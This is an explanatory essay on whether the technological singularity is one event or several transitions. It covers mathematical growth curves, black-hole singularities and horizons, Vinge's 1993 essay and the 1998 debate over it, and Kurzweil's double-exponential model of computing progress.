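# The technological singularity as one event or several transitions

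## What is a singularity in mathematics and physics, and what did futurists borrow from it?

The technological singularity is a break in human history that some futurists expect technology to cause, mainly through machines more intelligent than people. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word for runaway technical change in the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the idea its best-known form. People now use the word for a moment, a period or a kind of change, so they can agree on the facts about a new machine and still disagree about whether the singularity has happened.

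In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people were already in it. The journalist Harsh Shivam compared these and similar remarks in *AI singularity explained* and concluded that the speakers were using the same words for different positions. Hassabis's phrase suggests an event still ahead, while Altman's implies something that lasts and has already begun. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reads the economist Robin Hanson's history of growth as implying that several singularities have already taken place. Some of this confusion comes from mathematics and physics, where the word had several meanings before futurists adopted it.

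### Equations that reach infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. A singularity need not involve infinity. The absolute value function, which removes a number's minus sign, has a V-shaped graph that is finite everywhere but has a singularity at the tip, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Other singularities come only from the coordinates used to describe something. For example, a traveller's longitude jumps by 180 degrees when they walk straight across the North Pole, even though the Earth's surface is smooth there.

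Futurists care mostly about functions of time. A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a growth equation becomes infinite. Only some growth equations have one.

Exponential growth follows the equation x' = kx, where x' is the speed at which x grows and k is a constant. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest, so each doubling takes the same time. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and t is the time. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, or 2 per cent a year, x doubles about every 35 years. It reaches about 2.7 after 50 years and about 485 million after 1,000 years, but it is finite at every date.

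Hyperbolic growth follows the equation x' = kx², so the percentage growth rate, kx, rises with x. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating over time gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t). The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), which is year 50 with the same starting values as before.

| Year | Exponential curve | Hyperbolic curve | Hyperbolic growth rate at that moment, per year |
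|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 | 16% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

Each doubling of the hyperbolic curve takes half as long as the one before it (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. After year 50 the formula gives meaningless values, such as −50 for year 51. But the two curves are hard to tell apart early on. After ten years the exponential curve has reached 1.22 and the hyperbolic curve 1.25, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

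The choice of equation is therefore decisive for anyone who thinks of the singularity as a dated event. Of the two curves, only the hyperbolic one has a special date, when it goes to infinity. An exponential curve doesn't even have a point at which it turns steep, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes.

Sandberg writes the general case as x' = gx^φ, where x is the growing quantity, g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly x drives its own growth. Growth is exponential when φ = 1, but for any φ above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date. With x₀ = 1 and g = 0.02, that date is year 50 for φ = 2, year 500 for φ = 1.1 and year 5,000 for φ = 1.01. A small error in estimating φ can therefore move the date by centuries or change whether there is one.

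A quantity can grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and still remain finite at every date. The roboticist Hans Moravec explored one equation that behaves this way, x' = (1 + log x)x. Starting from 1, x reaches about 5.6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and about 190 million after three.

An equation can reach infinity when the physical system it describes merely stops. If a bouncing ball loses the same fraction of its energy at every bounce, the gaps between bounces shrink in a fixed ratio, so infinitely many bounces fit into a few seconds. In this idealised equation, the frequency of bouncing goes to infinity at the moment when the ball comes to rest.

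The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argue that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, so a growth model in which it does is not a plausible account of how knowledge grows. Sandberg replies that a model can fit the present and the near future well and still break down later. He takes the infinity as a sign that growth will change its character near the date when the model reaches it, or that factors outside the model will begin to matter. His reply is convincing, but it turns year 50 in the example into a deadline by which the quantity must have left the curve. We cannot tell from the equation whether that will happen in year 20 or year 49, or what will come afterwards.

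### The singularity of a black hole and its horizon

Physicists use the word chiefly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, and says that specialists have not agreed on a strict definition. The most widely accepted criterion is that a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that stops short and cannot be extended. Roughly speaking, a traveller on such a path would run out of spacetime after a finite time. A singularity is awkward to describe as a thing in a place, because locations do not exist where the geometry has broken down.

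Infinity often accompanies the breakdown. Near the singularity of a standard black hole, the curvature of spacetime grows without limit, and so do the forces that would stretch a falling body. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no known kind of runaway curvature is either necessary or sufficient for a path to end.

There is also a dispute over whether singularities show that general relativity fails. Many physicists think the theory has reached the limit of its range and that a quantum theory of gravity may do better. Newton's law of gravity similarly gives infinite values for bodies of zero size, and nobody concludes that nature contains such infinities. Others accept the prediction of singularities as a surprising but consistent description of the world. Futurists who speak of a point where existing models fail are borrowing from the first view.

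The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. The singularity is distinct from the horizon and lies inside it. For the simplest kind of black hole, the horizon's distance from the centre depends only on the mass. It is about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun and a little under a centimetre for that of the Earth.

Suppose someone falls into a black hole, flashing a lamp at every tick of her watch. An observer at a safe distance receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never receives the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. To the observer, she seems to freeze just above the horizon. She sees her watch run as usual, and no measurement she could make on the spot would reveal the horizon.

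Conditions at a horizon need not be extreme. A ball of water at everyday density, with a couple of hundred million times the Sun's mass, would already lie within its own horizon, and it would fit inside Jupiter's orbit. The horizon stops signals from coming out, but general relativity still works there and describes the traveller's fall beyond it. The theory fails only at the singularity, further in.

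Popular accounts tend to merge the singularity with the event horizon. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, a newsletter essay of October 2026, says that nobody could observe anything past the point at which spacetime breaks down. But an observer outside a black hole already can't see past the horizon. In remarks that appeared in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described only the horizon. He said that whoever falls in crosses it and permanently loses contact with the rest of the universe, while everything still seems the same as before. The choice of image affects what people would expect to see, because a society could cross a horizon without noticing but would almost certainly notice if its theories stopped working.

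### What futurists borrowed

Futurists took three ideas from this material: infinite growth from the hyperbolic curve, the failure of existing models from the centre of the black hole, and a limit on foresight from the event horizon. They borrowed these ideas loosely. Sandberg reports that few people, if any, believe that progress will literally become infinite, and complains that critics take the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A black hole's horizon blocks signals from a region of space, but nobody receives signals from the future in any case. Futurists use "horizon" to mean a date beyond which present knowledge supports no forecast.

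Futurists combined these ideas with claims about thinking machines, which often use three other terms. A *superintelligence* is an intelligence far better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A *feedback loop* is a process whose output speeds up the process itself, such as AI that improves AI research. An *intelligence explosion* is runaway improvement in which smarter machines design still smarter ones. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965.

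An intelligence explosion and a savings account are both feedback loops, so we can infer little about the shape of growth from the loop alone. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, φ falls below 1. With φ = 0.5 and the same starting values as before, the quantity reaches only 2.25 after 50 years, and its percentage growth rate declines throughout.

None of the three borrowed ideas implies the other two, so they need not share a single date. Infinite growth comes closest, since an equation that reaches infinity must fail to describe any real population or economy. But other knowledge can remain valid when one equation fails. World population stayed close to a hyperbolic curve until about 1970 and then departed from it, and demographers continued their work with different models. Growth toward infinity can also be predictable, since the hyperbolic equation gives a forecast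 to any desired precision for every moment before year 50.

Models can fail even when growth doesn't accelerate. Sandberg describes a case, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly. If people score 100 on some scale and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines catch up in year 45 and keep improving at the same rate. Growth is far from infinite, but every model that assumed people were the most intelligent agents is now wrong. Superintelligence could also arrive this way, without an intelligence explosion.

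In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor to an online debate about Vinge's idea argues that such a failure would not end forecasting. Butterflies understand nothing of human thought, but they avoid large animals, including people, and this crude model of human behaviour serves them well enough. People might likewise predict the aspects of a superior mind's conduct that matter most to them. The analogy shows that a mind can predict something about a greater one without fully understanding it. It supports only that modest conclusion, because evolution had a very long time to tune the butterfly's reflex, while people would be meeting such a mind for the first time.

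Foresight can be limited even when nothing is infinite and the model is correct. Sandberg cites work by Kay Hamacher on a simple market in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a good each round by fixed rules. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence is chaotic, and any initial uncertainty about the state of the market grows exponentially. If the uncertainty doubles each round, an error of 1 per cent becomes 64 per cent after six rounds, and measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four rounds. Prices stay within ordinary bounds, but even a forecaster who knows the rules completely cannot predict them twenty rounds ahead.

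## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the singularity?

We know of von Neumann's remark from a May 1958 tribute by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history. After that point, life as people knew it could not go on. Vinge quotes the passage in his 1993 essay but remarks that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge used the word more narrowly, writing, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

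"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function doesn't approach any single value, finite or infinite. Von Neumann certainly knew the term, but we can't tell from a paraphrase whether he meant it in this sense.

### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the singularity, an opinion column in the magazine *Omni*, to January 1983. (History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates it to January 1993.) In an extract reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition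 "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the prospect already haunted science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

Vinge's comparison of the singularity to a black hole merges the black hole's centre with its horizon, as popular accounts often do. From the start, he wanted to convey both that the change would be too large for existing theories and that people living before it could not see past it.

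In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoids having to describe the singularity by having his characters miss it. They skip the critical period inside stasis fields, which stop time for anyone in them. When they come out, Earth is almost empty, and they argue about what happened to everyone else.

He set out the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored.

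### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge begins with four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent mind. The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be considered superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

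Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. If the four were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of success, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But they aren't independent, because by Vinge's own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware could block all three.

Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected this trend to lead to superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

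Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where experts disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume. If so, the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years, until 2007, and closing the larger one takes about 50, until 2042, which is outside Vinge's window. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so a self-aware machine would arrive some time after hardware parity.

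Vinge argued that such minds would speed up progress. Natural selection tests a solution by whether the animals that have it survive. People can run the test in their heads, and he said this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could. Machines that ran these simulations even faster would outpace human thought in the same way. He also saw no reason why the new minds would not create even more intelligent ones, each in a shorter time. This is Good's intelligence explosion, to which Vinge added a warning that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. His argument is an analogy from only two earlier cases, evolution and human thought, and he derived no rate of progress from them.

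He then concludes that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Speed alone might not have this effect, and Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind is a human-level mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through eleven and a half days in one second of our time. A *strongly superhuman* mind would also differ in kind from a human one. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to any human insight.

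In *Technological Singularity*, the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, Vinge (1993) describes how strongly superhuman minds might differ in kind from human ones. They could communicate at rates far beyond speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to fit the problem. Vinge thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they are based on isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels. This is a more specific reason for models to fail than speed, since economics, law and ethics are all based on separate, lasting individuals.

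Finally, Vinge lists symptoms that people should see before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did productive work and true technological unemployment arrived at last. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, new ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that his imagination might be fading with age. Other artists would face the same difficulty as science-fiction writers. He had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

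Vinge thought the singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. His only analogy for what would happen a month or a day later was the rise of humankind.

### An event without a clear date

Vinge calls the singularity an event and a point, but he also writes of people sliding toward an edge, and he compares the approach to the shock that forms as a gas flow passes a critical speed. He describes gradual change most clearly in his account of *intelligence amplification* (IA), his name for the routes that build on human intelligence with networks and interfaces.

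Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and local networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. In his view, every improvement in people's access to information was already, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

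If he was right about the workstation, superhuman intelligence as measured by test scores already existed when he gave the talk, yet there had been no runaway and no general failure of models. He evidently meant something beyond a perfect test score, but he gave no threshold. We can at least imagine the day engineers on the AI route switch on a machine that outthinks everybody, but on the IA route people gain a little from each new tool, so any date for the crossing would be arbitrary.

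Vinge also describes the essence of the singularity in two different ways, as superhumanity in one passage and as the "intellectual runaway" in another. A superhuman mind could appear without setting off a runaway. He calls the runaway "exponential", which doesn't help to date it.

Replying to a group of critics in 1998, Vinge said that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He liked the word's picture of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

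Bostrom, one of the critics, found three claims in Vinge's use of the term: superintelligence, unpredictability, and extremely fast progress, which Bostrom called "verticality". He asked whether, if superintelligence and verticality came about but the future remained predictable, there would have been no singularity or Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Vinge answered that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that once it exists, it will yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

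That left unpredictability inside the concept, in a weaker form, and speed outside it.

### Unknowable, or only hard to forecast?

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The debate continued from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Hanson selected posts from that debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

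The critics objected mainly to the word "unknowable". In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He had also compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people.

Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People have general language and general methods of reasoning, so they should be able to understand a greater mind at least in outline, if someone explains it. He thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, with many possible outcomes, but not unknowable beyond some point. Vinge granted that he had no "killer argument" against this, and his view had moved closer to Hanson's over the previous five or ten years, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper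 than a person's, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing giving it extraordinary intuition, and that people could imagine such a creature fairly well.

Damien Sullivan, a member of the list, went further than Hanson. He held that all undamaged minds can understand the same things, because a person can in principle follow any computation step by step. Other minds might have more speed and memory, but an open-minded human with enough time could understand anything they did. A mind a million times faster than ours would do in one day what takes us some 2,700 years, so a person might understand its plans only long after they had stopped mattering. A contributor to the list accepted this in July 1998, in *Re: The Singularity*, but held that it would still be understanding even if it was obsolete when it came, like an old processor's attempt to crack codes that a much newer one changes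 every day.

The same contributor distinguished failing to predict the future from failing to imagine it. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, but Benjamin Franklin did imagine preserving bodies for later revival, without knowing whether it would happen. On this reading, Vinge feared that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. This distinction resolves much of the dispute. People have always been poor at long-range forecasting, so that record is no evidence for Vinge's claim. He needed to show that imagination would fail too, and his best support was the idea of minds that merge, split and change size. But he had just described such minds, which suggests that people can imagine at least some of what lies beyond the singularity.

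The physicist Michael Nielsen made a different argument against "unknowable". He held that prediction doesn't require certainty, only judging some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Nielsen thought we could use physics to make similar judgements about a world of superintelligent machines. Those machines would probably be unable to send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach. But from such limits we can learn what a superintelligence cannot do and very little about what it will choose to do. Nielsen himself was unsure how much anyone could say about future political and economic institutions. Finney's butterfly,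 which avoids people without understanding them, also supports the middle position that some prediction is possible without full understanding.

Yudkowsky defended the strong view, arguing that evolution, game theory and the everyday laws of physics, which people use to reason about any society, would no longer apply after a superintelligence arrived. When asked what life would be like then, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He also thought the singularity was both good and almost certain to happen. Vinge found this combination strongly appealing on an emotional level and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that successful ideologies have often presented their cause as both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

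Part of the dispute was about how believing the singularity to be "unknowable" affects people. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can anticipate the consequences of present actions, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick read Vinge as describing only a barrier to confident anticipation, and wanted hard thinking and public dialogue instead of reverence. Both he and Hanson repeated Sandberg's complaint that people use the word to end inquiry, the way believers use the will of God. Leitl (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, argued by contrast that forecasts spanning decades of dramatic growth give people the illusion that they can plan their strategies sensibly.

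Vinge's answer supports Leitl less than the word "unknowable" suggests. Vinge liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and said that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow. He called only the mild form of his claim very credible, namely that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and harder to know. Hanson then largely dropped the objection. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object to "less understandable".

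Only the mild claim, that the world could become less understandable than it was in the past, survived the debate. The difference could be slight or vast, and neither would imply a date for the singularity.

### How fast would it have to be?

After addressing unknowability, Hanson thought the real issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that the result is hard to imagine if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge was radical in expecting such a transformation within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

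Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that drive it speed up. He saw two problems with this claim if progress is measured by growth in world output. Growth had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

Finney answered that primitive tools might do little until they passed some threshold of ability, and that computers were still a tiny fraction of the world's thinking power. He suggested that if computers grew to millions or billions of times humanity's thinking power, and used methods as good as human ones, problem-solving might improve by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their present rate, the economy might double only about every two years, and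 he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky had offered a way to get faster growth, in which human-equivalent computers do the research that speeds up computers. They take two years to double their speed. The next doubling also takes two years of their own time, but that is now only one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth again, and it depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought.

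Hanson doubted that history fits the assumption, because world population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time of computer hardware. He did not think anybody would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of hardware researchers doubled the next year. Sullivan added that the loop was already running, since engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible course of events.

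Max More, another of the invited critics, accepted that superintelligence might appear suddenly but expected its effects to spread gradually. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, others' cooperation and time to build things, and that most of the organisations it dealt with would be slow. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge continued to expect a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

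Hanson had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept for people to examine, but eventually decided that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He took Vinge's views on when this would happen and how fast the changes would follow to be separate opinions, which Vinge would not defend at length. This verdict is a little harsh, since it leaves out Vinge's claim about understanding, but it is right to treat speed as a separate question. A transition that took a century would satisfy both of Vinge's points, and people living through it might never notice an event.

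Yudkowsky had anticipated the confusion over what the singularity meant. In a parody of the King James Bible, he described it revealing itself to a mathematician as self-reference, to a nanotechnologist as control over matter and to an economist as rapid but knowable growth. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* objected to examining Vinge's concept at all. Its references to the writer's own account of a self-improving AI suggest that Yudkowsky wrote this too. It argued that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, and that the real subject was what would happen on Earth. Hanson had chosen a single author's concept to keep the term from meaning different things to different people. Both had a point, because a future event doesn't depend on anyone's definition, but without a shared one the participants could not tell whether they were predicting the same event.

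### Many routes to one threshold

In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge divided the future into three cases. The singularity might not happen, or at least not recognisably, or there might be a *hard takeoff*, which is a sudden transition, or a *soft takeoff*, which is a gradual one. Each case could come about through many mechanisms. Vinge added two routes to the four he had given in 1993. One was the evolution of fine-grained distributed systems, which are networks of very many small processors. The other was "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines come to work as a single superorganism.

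Vinge also ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff through distributed systems first. He put no singularity second, because engineers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. IA and Metaman tied for third. The entries he named did not include an AI built as a single project.

In his argument for the second entry, Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 who had to explain why superhuman machines never arrived. He invented a rule for them, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in hardware gives only linear progress in software. He did not claim that the rule was true, but used it to look for signs of whether the singularity was coming. He would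 bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept to deterministic engineering. But if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for very powerful systems, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

In 2007 Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which he lists as *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* In the title, as in his 1998 division, the singularity is a single thing that either happens or doesn't. How people might reach it, and how quickly, can vary.

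Some members of the list doubted that the singularity was a single thing even in this sense. Michael Lorrey argued that it is a horizon, which recedes as people approach it. As people become more intelligent they see further, so the incomprehensible part of the future always stays ahead of them. He thought that to someone from a much less technical society, the members of the list were already beyond the singularity.

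Vinge conceded part of this in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), agreeing that someone who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas ordinary human flexibility had been enough to adapt to earlier horizons. Second, "horizon" implies that the same traveller arrives on the far side. Vinge compared the change to a few-celled embryo growing into a child. The child contains everything the embryo was, but we would hardly say that the embryo had travelled to a new place.

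Whether Vinge's singularity is one event depends partly on who describes it. People who stay as they are would see a threshold beyond which other minds do things they can no longer follow, while people who change along with the technology may see only a series of improvements.

The gentlest of Vinge's routes, the Metaman version, is the hardest to reconcile with a single event. Vinge recalled that an audience member at an AI conference in 1982 thought it had happened centuries ago. Sullivan made a similar argument. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the head of a large company makes decisions that depend on more prior thinking than any individual could do. Language, money, writing and law had already joined people into superhuman organisations, he wrote, so in terms of superhuman achievements the singularity had already happened or was still under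 way. Vinge's definition does not clearly exclude this view, because he counted a network together with its users as a possible superhuman mind and never said how closely the parts must work together.

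## What did Ray Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so profoundly, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil reached the idea by trying to predict when technologies would arrive, whereas Vinge reached it as a novelist who could no longer see far enough ahead to set a story in the future. In the 1970s, Kurzweil decided that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, even when the engineers get them to work, so he began to model how quickly electronics, memory and communications were improving. He later extended these trends far into the twenty-first century.

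He is vague about when this period begins. He wrote in 2005 that people were already in the early stages of the transition, but he also called the singularity an "imminent event". In a question-and-answer piece, *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he wrote that the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for people without enhanced minds to follow. People differ in what they can follow, so this test doesn't identify a particular day.

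### One period among six epochs

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of holding information. The first epoch is physics and chemistry, in which information is held in the structure of atoms and molecules. In the second it is held in DNA, and in the third in brains. The fourth epoch is technology, which holds information in hardware and software designs. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy of the universe so that they compute.

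Kurzweil's singularity starts with the fifth epoch. He writes in one place that it spreads through the universe in the sixth, and in another that the sixth is its aftermath. The singularity would last much longer under the first description. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so spreading through it from Earth would take tens of thousands of years unless something can travel faster than light, which Kurzweil considers possible but highly speculative.

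The period also contains several revolutions. Kurzweil expected genetics to peak in the 2010s, nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules) to mature in the 2020s, and human-level AI to arrive by the end of that decade. He thinks the singularity results from such revolutions reinforcing one another. His singularity is therefore one event only in the sense that the Industrial Revolution was, since steam power, ironmaking and cotton manufacturing changed at different times.

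### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his forecasts from a rule he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The rule starts from the observation that evolution, in biology or technology, uses the results of one stage to produce the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers make further improvements faster. Success also brings in more money for research. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

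Progress with any particular method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limit. Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing has had five methods: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

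To test the rule, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. This is his best evidence, because anyone can count calculations and look up prices. But four successful handovers don't prove that a fifth will follow. Kurzweil expects one because he thinks ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options, whereas an animal population runs out of food and space. That is a fair reason to expect progress to continue in some form, but it doesn't show that the next method will arrive in time to sustain the trend.

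Kurzweil extends the rule from computers to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thinks doubles every decade. He therefore concludes that the twenty-first century will see some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice that rate, it yields 20 years of progress. The second yields 40, the tenth yields 10,240, and the total for the century is 20,460, close to his figure. However, technical progress as a whole has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether its rate has doubled.

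### Why his curve never reaches infinity

Kurzweil says that, mathematically, the singularity involves "no discontinuity, no rupture". His model begins with computing power per dollar, V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. This gives W' = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds total spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate, so that W' = kNW. The percentage growth rate, kN, then grows exponentially too, and Kurzweil calls the result a *double exponential*.

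The solution in his essay contains a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², for which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. But the curve he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), which produces these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that moment |
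|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2049 | about 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The doubling time halves about every 57 years, so it becomes very short but, unlike that of a hyperbolic curve, never reaches zero.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula for the growth of computing gives a finite value for every date, but those values eventually exceed what is physically possible. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the computing capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. By the formula, $1,000 would buy more than that in 2131. Actual growth would have to fall below this curve at some point, just as it must fall below a hyperbolic one.

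Kurzweil's law doesn't imply infinite progress by any date, though some critics have read that into his figures. He predicted that the world would make another twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, assumes that the intervals keep halving and says that the series "quickly veers into the absurd". Intervals of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on add up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, the intervals are about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

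Sandberg's better objection is that spending on computers in Kurzweil's equations grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge, which is partly why the equations stay finite. If knowledge also raised spending by making the economy richer, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil includes this link in his verbal account, where he says that people spend more on computers because computers have become more effective.

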